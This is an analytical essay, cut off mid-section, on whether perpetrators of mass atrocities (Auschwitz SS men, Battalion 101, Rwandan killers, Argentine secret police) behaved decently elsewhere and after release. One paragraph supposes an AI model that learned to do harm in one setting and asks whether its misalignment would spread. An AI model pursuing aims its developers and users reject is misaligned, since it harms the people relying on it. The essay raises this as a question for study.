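# Moral compartmentalization in ordinary people who commit serious harm

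## What is moral compartmentalization, and what would count as evidence of it?

Moral compartmentalization is a lasting pattern in which a person does serious wrong in one sphere of life and meets ordinary moral standards in others. A sphere is a part of life with its own setting, people and expectations, such as a family, a workplace, a church or a military unit. Gerhard Palitzsch, a non-commissioned SS officer at Auschwitz who personally carried out hundreds of executions at the "Death Wall", seems to fit. The Auschwitz Museum's *The Private Lives of the SS in Auschwitz* (2013) includes the account of Helena Kłysowa, a 19-year-old Pole whom the occupation authorities made to work in his house. She looked after his children and thought him "a wonderful man" who loved them madly and treated her well. She could not believe it when she learned that he was the terror of the camp.

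A person can meet this definition without being exceptionally good outside the harmful sphere. The definition also leaves the cause open, whereas other writers build a cause into the word. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Rozuel (2011) quotes in *The Moral Threat of Compartmentalization*, uses it to describe a society in which each sphere has its own norms. Some psychologists use it for the way people sort good and bad beliefs about themselves into separate identities (patient as a parent, awkward with strangers), which someone can do without harming anybody.

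### What it is not

Many people would call Palitzsch a hypocrite. On the usual account, though, a hypocrite sends a false signal: he condemns in public what he does in private. A camp executioner who makes no secret of his work sends no such signal. Ordinary usage may be wider than that. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, ran seven experiments with 3,468 participants, who read about a worker in a "sin industry" such as tobacco who secretly did good deeds. Participants judged him more hypocritical when he gave anonymously to an anti-smoking cause than when he gave to an anti-obesity cause. They took the anti-smoking gift as a way of feeling less guilty than he ought to. By that standard, a perpetrator who consoles himself with his kindness at home is a hypocrite as well as compartmentalized, while one who feels no need of consolation is only compartmentalized.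 (The experiments measured how people judge such a man, and leave open how often such men exist.)

A person who compartmentalizes remembers what he did, whereas dissociative identity disorder, once called multiple personality disorder, involves distinct identities and usually gaps in memory between them. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "doubling" for the idea that a perpetrator's self divides into two functioning wholes. Griffin points out in *The role of heroic doubling in terrorist radicalisation* that even doubling does not require the disorder.

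Psychopathy hidden behind a normal appearance is harder to exclude. A psychopath lacks remorse and deep attachment in every relationship, so he should eventually exploit the people closest to him too. Harding (2025) reports in *What Really Happened Inside the Home of the Monster of Auschwitz* that American psychologists examined Rudolf Höss, the Auschwitz commandant, at Nuremberg and found no sign of psychopathy, which is useful evidence about him but not about other perpetrators.

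Unnoticed moral decline can also look like compartmentalization. A man may behave worse in every part of his life while his neighbours go on judging him by what he used to be. Compartmentalization requires decent conduct during the same years as the harm, so a reputation earned earlier is not evidence for it. Where dates are available, they can be used to tell the two apart.

### Five ways harm and decency can coexist

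People may stop applying their moral standards to particular acts, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement* describes this as people convincing themselves that an act is permissible without changing the standards it violates. They then feel no self-sanction, the guilt that holds people to their own standards.

They may instead believe that a job comes with different standards, a view known as role morality. An account manager whom Rozuel interviewed called a client's high-interest loans to people with poor credit "hardly moral", but said she would do the same if she owned the company. Kellogg Insight's *Could Bringing Your "Whole Self" to Work Curb Unethical Behavior?* (2019) describes supporting evidence that employees who keep their business and personal lives apart are more likely to behave badly at work.

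A moral code can also be strict but parochial, binding people firmly towards their own group and weakly or not at all towards outsiders. Höss's wife Hedwig kept what her daughter remembered as a happy home. Stanisław Dubiel, the prisoner who tended her garden, testified to a Polish judge in 1946 that she told him Poles were there to work until they died, and that she held that all Jews must disappear from the earth (*Stanisław Dubiel*).

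Some people may treat their good acts as offsetting their bad ones. Two proposed effects are moral licensing, in which a good deed makes a later bad deed more likely, and moral cleansing, in which guilt leads to good deeds. The evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *Do-gooder or ne'er-do-well* reports that some researchers find this balancing, while others find that one ethical or unethical act leads to more acts of the same kind.

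Or the decency is a front, and the person keeps it up because it is useful.

These explanations predict different things, at least in their pure forms:

| Explanation | Guilt | Secrecy | After the setting ends | Conduct in unrelated spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards switched off for some acts | Little, unless the justification collapses | Little among people who share the justification | Harm stops once nothing supports the justification | Ordinary, with ordinary guilt |
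| Different standards for a role | Little over the work; some over doing it badly | Little inside the institution | Harm stops with the job and may resume in a similar one | Ordinary |
| Standards that cover only some people | None over outsiders | None among insiders | Mistreatment of outsiders continues where there is a chance | Kind to insiders, harsh to outsiders |
| Good acts offset bad ones | Real, and good deeds relieve it | Harm may be hidden; good deeds need no audience | Less harm, and less need to compensate | Better than ordinary, especially after harm |
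| Decency as a front | Little; mostly fear of exposure | High | Harm continues wherever it pays | Bad where nobody is looking |

Guilt is the weakest of these tests, because researchers mostly have only the perpetrator's word for it. The last two columns are more useful. Even so, a single life rarely fits only one row, and Palitzsch's does not. Prisoners came to his house to do the heavy work, and Kłysowa could not speak to them while he was at home, because they feared that he would write down their numbers and that they would die in the camp. He was therefore a danger to prisoners at home too. He seems to have treated people differently according to who they were more than where he was, which fits a parochial code better than a role. But he was good to a Polish maid, which a parochial code does not obviously predict. An SS court later convicted him of theft, so his honesty had limits even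 by the SS's own rules. He died in 1944, so nobody can know how he would have lived after the war.

### Problems with the evidence

Much of the testimony that perpetrators were good in private comes from people with a reason to give it. In The Week's *The daughter of Auschwitz's commandant*, Höss's daughter Brigitte called him "the nicest man in the world", and she told Harding that he kissed and hugged the children at bedtime. There is no need to doubt that he did, but she was describing her own father, and she was between seven and eleven when she lived beside the camp.

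Courtroom witnesses can be even weaker evidence. Victor Capesius, the Auschwitz pharmacist, took regular turns on the ramp selecting arrivals from Hungary, some of whom he knew from his years as a manager for Bayer. At his trial in Frankfurt, a former schoolmate who had become a pastor testified for the defence. Langbein records in *アウシュヴィッツの人間（６）*, a Japanese translation of part of his book on the people of Auschwitz, that the pastor spoke at length about the piety and good works of Capesius's family, which is hardly evidence about Capesius himself. Co-defendants have a different bias, since each gains if the court sees the whole group as decent men under orders.

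Setkiewicz (2021), introducing *The Private Lives of the Auschwitz SS*, notes that SS men described packing their lunches, spending the day at the office and going home to their wives and children. Former prisoners, understandably, portrayed nearly all of them negatively. Höss wrote in his memoir that the gassings distressed him so much that he often drank himself to sleep. They may have, but he was writing in captivity and had every motive to claim a conscience. Relatives' memories can also fail without any intent to deceive. Joseph (2024) reports in *Legacy of a monster* that Höss's son Hans Jürgen at first recalled none of the horrors next door when a film-maker interviewed him.

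Setkiewicz values the testimony of the maids, whom Maria Jędrysik, a researcher at the Auschwitz museum, interviewed in 1974. As Poles, they started out hostile to Germans, so their praise went against their prejudice. They had not seen their employers in the camp, so what happened there did not affect how they saw them at home. Setkiewicz concludes that their picture is objective and close to reality, which slightly overstates the case. Thirty years had passed, and the maids could describe how their employers behaved at home but not how they behaved in the camp.

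Private conduct also has parts that family members do not see, or do not mention. According to Dubiel, the family's gardener, the Höss household ran on goods from the camp stores, many of which the SS had taken from Jews on their way to the gas chambers. In one year he brought the house three 85-kilogram bags of sugar. Every day he fetched five litres of milk, of which the family paid for one and a quarter. When a batch of Höss's canned pork went bad, Höss sent it to the prisoners' kitchen and took fresh meat in exchange. Dubiel also knew where the household got the flour for the Christmas tree biscuits that Brigitte remembered. His testimony gives reason for caution about apparent kindness, too. Höss stopped Dubiel's execution three times, but Dubiel, who was useful to the couple because he could get them things, was emphatic that neither of them acted on moral grounds.

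Rozuel, following MacIntyre, gives a more general reason why such gaps are common. The people who know someone at work rarely meet the people who know him at home, so few witnesses see both parts of his life.

Finally, the evidence is biased toward perpetrators whom researchers can find. About 8,200 SS men and 200 female overseers served at Auschwitz, according to the Auschwitz Museum's *The trial of Rudolf Höss and other SS garrison*, and courts tried fewer than 800 of them. A historian selected the 22 SS men and their families covered in the maids' book, and most of the camp's core garrison slept in barracks, where no maid could observe them. Not all 22 homes were gentle. Another maid often saw the wife of an officer named Güssgen covered in bruises and guessed that he had caused them. In fraud and espionage the bias may be worse, because investigators never catch the people with the most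 convincing fronts. Writers are also more drawn to perpetrators who were gentle at home than to those who were brutal there too.

Good evidence of moral compartmentalization would come from witnesses with nothing to gain and describe how the perpetrator behaved during the same years as the harm, in parts of life unconnected to it. It would also need a comparison, because we should expect some perpetrators to behave decently elsewhere even without compartmentalization.

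### How many decent perpetrators to expect without any mechanism

Suppose everyone has two scores, one for the tendency to do serious harm and one for everyday decency, and both follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the scores correlate at −0.3, so more harmful people tend to be less decent, but the link is weak. Now consider the 5% of people with the highest harm scores.

People in that group average about 2.06 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean for harm. Multiplying by the correlation of −0.3 puts their average decency about 0.62 standard deviations below the mean. That is clearly worse than other people, but individuals vary widely around the group's average, with a standard deviation of about 0.96. The population's median decency is therefore 0.62 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.65, of the group's standard deviations above its average. If decency in the group follows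 a bell curve, about 26% of its members are at least that decent.

Roughly a quarter of the most harmful people would be more decent than the typical person. With a correlation of −0.6, the group's average decency falls to 1.24 standard deviations below the mean, the spread narrows to about 0.83, and the share drops to about 7%. With no correlation, the share is 50%.

If the correlation were −0.3, a group the size of the Auschwitz garrison, drawn from that most harmful 5%, would contain about 2,200 people of above-median decency. That would be enough to produce many surprising households, even if nobody in them had a second self or a silenced conscience. Nobody knows the true correlation, and the SS did not recruit by selecting the most harmful 5% of people. But if wartime postings determined who did harm more than temperament did, the correlation would be closer to zero and we would expect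 more decent perpetrators.

There is some reason to expect people's conduct in different settings to be only loosely correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out the case, argued by the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, that most people lack "global" character traits, meaning traits that show reliably across very different situations. People may behave much the same whenever a similar situation recurs, but differently in other kinds of situation. In one experiment, 70% of people who were alone went to help a woman they heard fall and cry out in the next room, but only 7% did when a stranger beside them failed to react. Critics doubt that such laboratory scenes reveal much about compassion, and street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts showed at least one bystander stepping in about 91% of the time. But the most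 common reply from defenders of virtue is that real virtue is rare. Those who make this reply accept that kindness in one setting is an unreliable guide to conduct in another.

Finding a loving father among mass killers is therefore weak evidence for any special mechanism. Finding more such people than the baseline predicts would be stronger evidence, as would finding lives that match one row of the table closely and the others badly.

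A similar question arises for AI models. Developers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that they and its users did not intend and would reject. If a model learned to do harm in one setting, would its misalignment appear in most of what it does, as a global change in character, or only in settings like that one?

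## Were people who carried out mass atrocities decent in the rest of their lives?

Historians and social scientists know a good deal about the ages, jobs and party memberships of people who took part in mass killings, but much less about how those people treated their families and neighbours. Writers who call perpetrators "ordinary" usually mean that they resembled the population they came from, which does not show whether they were decent in private.

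### The policemen at Józefów

The best-known evidence comes from Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men. Most were civilians from the Hamburg area whom the army considered too old for the front. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, pieced together their history from judicial investigations in the 1960s and early 1970s, in which officials interrogated 210 former members. The rank and file were 39 years old on average. Over 60% came from the working class, including many dock workers and truck drivers, and most of the rest had white-collar jobs, typically in sales. About 25% belonged to the Nazi Party. All had grown up before the Nazis took power, and many had families.

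On 13 July 1942 the battalion drove to the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. It had orders to send the young men to a labour camp and to shoot everyone else, some 1,500 women, children and old people. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, whom his men called "Papa Trapp", explained the task with tears in his eyes. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and a captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to hold his tongue, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward. During the day more men got out of the shooting by asking a sergeant for guard duty, looking busy around the trucks or saying that they could not go on, but most kept shooting until the end.

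In *Ordinary Men*, a chapter reprinted from his 1992 book, Browning (2024) estimates that 80 to 90% of the battalion's men took part in the killing. A core of them grew enthusiastic and volunteered for firing squads and "Jew hunts", the patrols that tracked down people hiding in the forests. A larger group shot when assigned but did not look for opportunities to kill. Fewer than 20% refused or evaded. Fear of punishment does not explain these numbers, because no defendant in hundreds of post-war trials could document a case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning puts more weight on conformity. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked isolation in a hostile country, and most refusers said that they were too weak to kill, not that killing was wrong. Even the battalion's most outspoken critic of the killing, a reserve lieutenant, once led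 his men to a massacre when Trapp was not there to protect him.

When so many members of a unit kill, the killers cannot differ much from the unit as a whole. If harmfulness and decency again correlate at −0.3, and the most harmful 85% of the unit do the killing, about 47% of the killers will be more decent than the unit's typical member. Even with a correlation of −0.6, the figure would be above 40%. We should therefore expect these men to have been about as good as husbands and neighbours as other middle-aged Hamburg reservists, at least before they left for Poland. Browning's sources could hardly show this directly, because the investigators wanted to know what the men had done in Poland and had little reason to ask how they treated their wives.

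Some of the policemen apparently behaved better when nobody was watching, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their decency were a front. Their orders for clearing ghettos required them to shoot infants and people in hiding, and many testified that they avoided doing so when they could. They had a reason to say this, since they were talking to investigators in a murder case. But at Józefów most of them did hold back from shooting infants, and an officer later warned his men to be more energetic.

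### Did they kill because they believed in it?

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen read the same battalion's records and reached a harsher conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners*. In Salon's *Ordinary people, extraordinary evil*, the psychologist James Waller, a critic of the book, summarises Goldhagen's thesis that an unusually violent, "eliminationist" antisemitism gripped Germany even before Hitler came to power and was the single cause of the Holocaust. Trapp's offer seems to support Goldhagen's view, since the men were free to decline and most still took part in the killing.

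Waller replies that German antisemitism in 1933 was not clearly worse than antisemitism in France, Poland or Russia, and that no single ideology could explain such a complex event. He also asks why similar killings happen in many cultures if the German cause was unique. This is a good objection to a general theory of genocide, but it does not settle what motivated one battalion, because people in different countries can commit mass killings for different reasons.

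Browning's best counter-evidence is that almost all the men were horrified at first. One fired past his victim on the fourth round, ran into the forest and vomited. Another woke from a nightmare that night, firing his gun into the barracks ceiling. But a man can be sickened by shooting people at close range and still believe that they ought to die. The interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism and the men did not bring it up, so Browning leaves its role open. A few details suggest that it mattered whether a killer could see the victims as people like himself. One policeman asked to stop after discovering that his second victim was a German Jew, a mother from Kassel with her daughter. The lieutenant who refused from the outset mentioned that he had known many Jews through his business.

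This dispute has limited bearing on whether perpetrators were decent in private, since Browning's conformist and Goldhagen's believer could both be kind to their children. The main difference is that the conformist would be expected to feel some guilt afterwards, while the believer would believe he had done nothing wrong.

### Fathers and farmers in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 offers a much larger sample. In about 100 days, soldiers, militias and civilians, largely from the Hutu majority, killed between half a million and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Local courts called gacaca later tried the suspects.

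Brehm, Uggen and Gasanabo (2016), in *Age, Gender, and the Crime of Crimes*, analysed 1,068,192 gacaca cases and found that defendants were most often about 34 years old. Ordinary crime peaks in adolescence and early adulthood, and people tend to give it up as they take on the duties of adult life. Brehm and colleagues argue that genocide can reverse this pattern, because men may come to see killing as one of those duties, a way of protecting their families and communities. Women more often faced charges for property crimes and relatively rarely for murder.

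Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who now publishes as Nyseth Nzitatira, later matched the trial records to individuals. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, estimate that the courts found about 230,000 people guilty of violence. Nearly 90% of all participants, looters included, were men. In one respect they resembled ordinary offenders, since a minority did a disproportionate share of the harm: 11% of people accounted for 25% of the violent crimes. (If everyone had committed the same number, it would have taken 25% of them.)

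Most participants in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda were probably married or had been, since about 87% of all Rwandan men aged 33 were, according to *Research shows middle-aged men led the violence in 1994 genocide in Rwanda* (2022), a summary from Ohio State University. This inference from population statistics shows only that the killers were like other men of their age. McDoom (2013), in *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide*, has more direct evidence from Tare, a rural community of 3,426 people. Being the head of a household raised a man's odds of joining a killing group at least sixfold, after allowing for age. Influence from other people also mattered, as each percentage-point increase in the share of other household members who took part raised a person's odds by 21 to 25%.

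Heading a household does not show that a man was good to the people in it. Organisers may also have asked for the head of the household when they came to the door. But McDoom reports that relations between Hutu and Tutsi in Tare had been good before the violence, and that the community had 38 mixed couples. Having Tutsi neighbours did not lower a man's odds of killing, so at least some of the killers must have lived peacefully beside the kind of people they went on to attack.

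It is less clear that such men compartmentalized. The killing in Tare took place in three episodes over four days, and across Rwanda about three-quarters of the guilty had committed a single crime. A farmer who joined one attack and went back to his fields hardly shows a lasting pattern, however kind he was at home. People also did not always keep harm and help apart. *A Dynamic Life-course Approach to Genocide* (Brehm, Uggen and McElrath, 2018) cites research showing that some Rwandans took part in the violence one day and rescued someone the next. A policeman who spent months clearing ghettos, or an SS man who worked at Auschwitz for years, fits the definition of compartmentalization much better.

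### Careers in the Argentine secret police

Ambition can also lead people into such work. Two men who refused to shoot at Józefów said they had businesses at home and did not need a career in the police. One of them, the lieutenant, was promoted anyway after his transfer back to Hamburg. Scharpf and Gläßel tested the idea in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, using the records of all 4,287 officers who entered the Argentine army from its academy between 1947 and 1975. Under the last dictatorship, 152 of them served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit behind the disappearance of thousands of people. The army promoted on merit and pushed out officers it had repeatedly passed over, so a poor start put an officer's whole career at risk.

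An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in Battalion 601 if he had graduated at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he had graduated at the bottom. Officers with poor grades were also more likely to face retirement and less likely to receive the advanced training that led to senior posts. Many who joined the battalion gained access to that training while serving there. Scharpf and Gläßel conclude that these men tried to rescue their careers by taking on work that better-placed rivals avoided. In DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026), Gläßel applies the same explanation, "plain career pressure", to Nazi killers, and the article compares it to Hannah Arendt's view of the SS official Adolf Eichmann. No comparable dataset exists for Nazi Germany, so the argument there rests on individual biographies.

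The Argentine result is convincing as a pattern but less convincing as an explanation of the officers' motives. More than 90% of officers at the very bottom of their class never served in the unit. Officers could request a posting there, but the general staff decided, so the figures do not cleanly separate volunteers from officers the army sent. Some members worked in logistics and may never have touched a prisoner. Ideology may also have played a part, since officers who had trained under earlier military governments were more likely to join.

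Class rank is also weak evidence of private character, because academic work and military leadership made up roughly 80% of the grade, and athletics and the disciplinary record made up the rest. If ambition was the motive, the same men might well have cheated or betrayed colleagues when a promotion was at stake. They would then be people whose standards generally gave way under career pressure, rather than good men who did wrong in only one part of their lives. Scharpf and Gläßel did not study how the officers behaved in other matters.

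### Who volunteered, and whom the organisers chose

An organisation that attracts or picks cruel people will contain fewer decent ones than chance would predict. Browning finds little sign of such selection among the conscripts of Battalion 101. They had not chosen the work, and Nazi Germany offered violent men more attractive careers elsewhere. The one possible exception is the share of party members, which was high for a mostly working-class group. The police may have preferred conscripts they considered politically reliable, but no document confirms this.

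The evidence of selection is much stronger for commanders and volunteers. Reinhard Heydrich's security office spent considerable time and effort choosing officers for the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile killing units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union. The journalist Gitta Sereny concluded that someone must also have taken special care to pick the 96 people, out of some 400 staff in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme, who were sent to run death camps in Poland.

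A perpetrator's harmless earlier occupation is not good evidence that his earlier views were harmless. Waldemar Klingelhöfer, an Einsatzgruppen officer, had been an opera singer, but DW reports that he had also joined an antisemitic association in 1920 and written a book about the influence of Jews and Freemasons in Russia, and that Heydrich and Himmler selected him personally.

The sociologist John Steiner, whose work Browning discusses, studied men who had volunteered for the SS and thought that many were "sleepers", with violent tendencies that stayed latent until conditions brought them out. His evidence included their high scores on the F-scale, a questionnaire meant to detect authoritarian personalities. The men took it after the war, so their answers may partly reflect the effects of their years in the SS.

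The men of Battalion 101 who killed most often had, to some extent, chosen to. After Józefów, the officers filled small firing squads with volunteers and men they knew to be willing, and mostly left the refusers alone. One refuser said that the officers wanted only "men" with them and regarded him as "no man". Something similar may have happened in Rwanda. In preliminary data from Brehm and colleagues, killers aged around 20 outnumbered those in their thirties among people guilty of at least five murders, so in age this group resembled ordinary violent criminals more than the typical participant did. Brehm and colleagues leave the question of how many of them had been violent before 1994 to future research. For now, compartmentalization more plausibly describes the reluctant majority than the most eager killers.

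### Sane is not the same as good

Much of this research began with the suspicion that the killers must have been mad or abnormal. In *Joe Somebody*, Dowdeswell (2008) calls one version of this idea the search for the "Nuremberg Mind". The examination of Höss at Nuremberg did not support it. Waller also argues that the fringes of a society do not contain enough people to kill on the scale of a genocide. An estimated one in five Hutu men committed violence in 1994, far too many for a rare disorder to explain.

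These are good reasons to reject mental illness as a general explanation. They are weak evidence about moral conduct, because a man can pass a psychiatric examination and still beat his wife or cheat his business partner. McDoom describes a growing consensus that perpetrators have few distinguishing characteristics. The work he cites includes that of the political scientist Scott Straus, who surveyed 210 convicted and self-confessed Rwandan killers and found them "ordinary in all but the crimes they committed". But ordinary people have faults, and if some husbands in a population are violent, a representative group of killers will include violent husbands too, even if killing doesn't change how anyone behaves at home.

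### Did the harm spread?

In Battalion 101, killing changed how the men behaved on duty. Most had never been in combat, and Browning argues that they grew brutal because they killed, not the other way round. A reserve lieutenant named Gnade once hurried his men back from Minsk so they would not have to take part in a massacre, but he later came to enjoy killing. Other policemen who had been horrified at Józefów were casually volunteering to kill within months.

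The effects also reached their free time. A policeman who did not drink said that most of his comrades drank heavily because of the shootings, since such a life was unbearable sober. According to research that Scharpf and Gläßel cite, secret police officers in Brazil suffered from insomnia, high blood pressure and depression, and being unable to talk about their work made these problems worse. This does not suggest that they kept the work separate from the rest of their lives, although none of it is immoral conduct towards other people.

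Theft was common among perpetrators, and the stolen supplies in Höss's kitchen are one example. Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader who directed the killing around Lublin, already had a record of corruption when Himmler insisted on keeping him. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of those guilty of violence in Rwanda were also guilty of property crimes. However, robbing victims is a poor test of whether the killers' wrongdoing spread to the rest of their lives, because they had already stopped treating those people as having any claims on them. Evidence on whether the Rwandan perpetrators stole from other Hutu would be more informative.

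There is even less evidence about violence at home. A maid saw bruises on the wife of one Auschwitz officer, but this is a single case, and he may have been violent before he came to the camp. Kammer and Greiner-Filsinger cite several studies to support the view that armed conflict can make violence seem normal and bring it into the home, but these studies concern conflict in general, not killers. To learn whether killing made men worse husbands and fathers, researchers would need to compare killers' households, before and after the killing, with those of similar men who did not kill. McDoom's map of Tare, which marks the homes of both killers and non-killers, would be a reasonable place to start.

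## What did perpetrators do once the violence ended?

If a person's wrongdoing depended on a particular setting, it should stop when that setting disappears. Many perpetrators of mass atrocity do appear to have gone home, found work and kept out of trouble, and a common claim is that they seldom reoffend.

The claim may well be true, but nobody seems to have measured it. No published recidivism rate (the share who commit a further crime after conviction or release) exists for people convicted at Nuremberg or by the Yugoslavia tribunal, or for Rwanda's released prisoners. *I Would Prefer to Be Famous* (Karstedt, 2018) compares two datasets on released war criminals, one from Nuremberg and one from The Hague, and covers the politics of their return, their admissions of guilt, memoirs and political activism. Researchers have to infer reoffending from evidence of this kind.

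### The welcome in West Germany

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, served 20 years for his part in forced and slave labour and left prison in 1966. He became famous as the "Nazi who said sorry". According to Karstedt, he never said sorry, and he lied about his knowledge of the Holocaust. In 1979 a journalist asked him whether he would rather be unknown with a clear conscience or famous as a war criminal. He answered, "I would prefer to be famous." Speer would count as a success in a recidivism study if he committed no new crime, even if he lied about his old ones.

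Some convicted industrialists did even better, returning to run large companies. Friedrich Flick, whose companies had used forced labour and profited from property stolen from Jews, was sentenced to seven years in prison. By the 1960s he was reputed to be West Germany's richest man, as O'Hare notes in *The Nazis who went from Nuremberg back into power*. Alfried Krupp, whose steel and arms business had used concentration camp prisoners, was sentenced to 12 years but released in 1951. The new state did not supply either man with slave labour, so that part of the harm would have stopped even if neither had changed.

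They also came home to a good reception. Karstedt (2011), in *Life after Punishment for Nazi War Criminals*, distinguishes a stereotype from a reputation. Employers and officials who meet an ordinary ex-prisoner often see only that he has been in prison, whereas a reputation exists among people who know him, and he can work on it. Karstedt (2015), in *Managing Criminal Reputations*, follows members of the Nazi elite who worked on their reputations while resuming their careers in the 1950s. Strupinskienė (2023), in *Life After Conviction at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia*, summarises Karstedt's account of the networks that helped them. Families, friends, professional circles and regional elites first hid suspects, then campaigned for prisoners' release and later found them suitable jobs.

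The occupying powers were lenient too. TIME's *War Crimes* reported that American authorities freed 54 lesser war criminals from Landsberg prison shortly before Christmas 1949, citing "good behavior". One of them, a former director of the chemicals firm I.G. Farben, left in a chauffeured limousine.

A burglar who left prison for a good job and admiring neighbours would probably reoffend less too. West German court records are also a doubtful guide to how Nazi perpetrators behaved after the war, because former Nazi officials made up most of the country's judges for several decades, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. This matters most for Nazi crimes, since such judges had less reason to overlook other offences, such as tax fraud by a former general.

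### "Exemplary prisoners"

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, created in the 1990s, had convicted 82 people by September 2017. It had no prison for long sentences, so it sent most of them to prisons around Europe. Van Wijk and Holá (2020), in *When Justice is Done*, interviewed officials who dealt with these prisoners. Norway put its first one under a strict regime because nobody knew what to expect. Officials there came to see the tribunal's convicts as "exemplary prisoners" who caused few problems and were unlikely to escape. Some of the prisoners stood up straight when a uniformed officer came in.

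This is decent evidence, because prison staff had no obvious sympathy with these men. But many of the convicts had been soldiers or officials, and a prison rewards the same discipline as an army. We can't infer much from their behaviour there about how they would act where nobody was giving orders.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied heavily on good conduct in prison as evidence of rehabilitation, one of its criteria for early release. In some decisions, good conduct was the only evidence. Dragan Obrenović, a former officer convicted of persecuting hundreds of civilians, earned credit for several years of reliable work as a kitchen assistant. The tribunal's president usually granted release after two-thirds of the sentence, and up to 2017 postponed it because of doubts about rehabilitation in only three cases. Van Wijk and Holá point out that the countries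 holding these prisoners had a motive to report favorably on them, since they were paying to imprison people who would leave the country once free.

The convicts were released without conditions or supervision, and they could not be recalled to prison. This is one reason so little is known about their later conduct. It also means that fear of a parole officer cannot explain any restraint they showed.

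The tribunal's successor has been stricter since 2019. It has refused several requests for release, and it released one former police general on condition that he not deny the crimes. Holá and Munivrana (2023), in *There is Something Special about War Criminals*, find that the successor's recent decisions focus on whether a prisoner has reflected critically on what he did, while Croatian courts still mainly assess the risk of reoffending. A prisoner can therefore easily satisfy the Croatian courts without having reflected on his crimes.

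### Free and unrepentant

Strupinskienė used media reports and 23 expert interviews to trace all 92 people whom the tribunal or its successor had convicted by September 2022. Sixty of them had left prison. She classed 36 of the 92 as active in public life, including eight who had returned to politics and eight who were giving their views from prison. Simo Zarić became deputy mayor of the Bosnian town where he had committed his crimes. Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat commander who planned and instigated crimes in the village of Ahmići, earned a master's degree in theology and often lectures on morality and God.

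Five of the 92 faced charges for other crimes. If all five had offended after release, they would make up about 8% of the 60, but Strupinskienė does not say when the alleged crimes took place, so the figure cannot be used as a recidivism rate. The crimes may well date from the wars. Van Wijk and Holá explain that international prosecutors deliberately kept their indictments narrow, which left other wartime crimes to national courts.

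Of the convicts who had received early release by 2017, only 19% had accepted personal responsibility and expressed remorse. Some of them later took it back. Biljana Plavšić, a former president of the Bosnian Serb republic, pleaded guilty but told the press after her release that she had done so to avoid other charges, including genocide. In 2016 she said she would act the same way again.

Audiences at home reward denial. Dragoljub Ojdanić, a former Yugoslav army chief, accepted his sentence and dropped his appeal, and the Serbian state reprimanded him for it. After he withdrew his confession and called the tribunal a "false" court, he was again welcome at state ceremonies. Esad Landžo, who had killed and tortured detainees at the Čelebići camp, went back with a film crew to apologise to individual victims, although his relatives told him not to. None of the victims forgave him. Landžo's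 remorse is more credible than most because he expressed it against his family's wishes and gained little from it. Other convicts' denials are weak evidence of what they privately feel, because they had something to gain from denying.

Some of the conduct Strupinskienė describes was not harmless. Vojislav Šešelj returned to parliament in Serbia, where he advocated violence against political opponents, journalists and human rights activists. Damir Došen, who had led a shift of guards at the Keraterm detention camp, joined an ultranationalist paramilitary group. Neither man necessarily committed a new offence, but this isn't what people usually mean by perpetrators returning to normal life.

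### "Good children" in Rwanda

Many of Rwanda's prisoners returned to the communities where they had killed, now under a government that had made reconciliation a national policy. Hollie Nyseth Nzitatira has followed some of them through their return. *Identity, Rituals, and Narratives* (Nyseth Brehm 2020), her earlier work on the project, draws on interviews with about 200 people before release, six months after and a year after. In DW's *Rwanda genocide* (2024), she described most of the 168 people in her study as "incredibly remorseful" and said that many had apologised within four months of leaving prison.

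She and John Gasana Gasasira also analysed interviews conducted with 129 former prisoners about four months after their return. The Weekly SA Mirror reports that the former prisoners sharply separated their past and present selves and insisted that they had become better, while minimising their part in the killing. They stressed that they had been good children. The researchers also interviewed 25 people convicted of other crimes, many of whom described lifelong delinquency.

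Both groups presumably wanted to make a good impression, so that alone does not explain the difference. We should also expect such a difference if the genocide drew in ordinary men while the courts for other crimes saw more habitual offenders. However, the first group had a better excuse available, because a man who killed in 1994 can say he was a good person led astray by a criminal government, which a habitual thief cannot. In *Techniques of Neutralization and Identity Work Among Accused Genocide Perpetrators*, Bryant, Schimke and colleagues found that leaders on trial also used their testimony to rationalise their acts and repair their identities. School records or the memories of Tutsi neighbours would be more convincing evidence about the former prisoners' childhoods than their own accounts.

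The perpetrators describe a good child who became a killer and then a better man. Their story doesn't quite fit compartmentalization, because the good and the bad come at different times.

Perpetrators may be distressed after prison because they feel guilty, but old age, illness and poverty can also make them depressed. Schnittker and Nyseth Nzitatira (2025), in *Guilt and depression in the aftermath of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda*, assessed the mental health of 168 people shortly before their release and twice afterwards. Repeating the interviews helps because a prisoner who exaggerates his guilt to please the authorities has less reason to do so once he is out. *Rebuilding Lives* (2026) examines the causes of the psychological distress that earlier studies found in people released after imprisonment for genocide. *Living through extended liminality*, based on interviews and focus groups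 in ten districts in 2021 and 2022, lists old age and physical and mental frailty among the things that kept former prisoners from settling back in.

### Why reoffending might be low

If very few of these people committed new crimes, that would be weak evidence that their character was the reason. People who had lived ordinary lives before the violence may simply have resumed them, but several other explanations also predict low reoffending.

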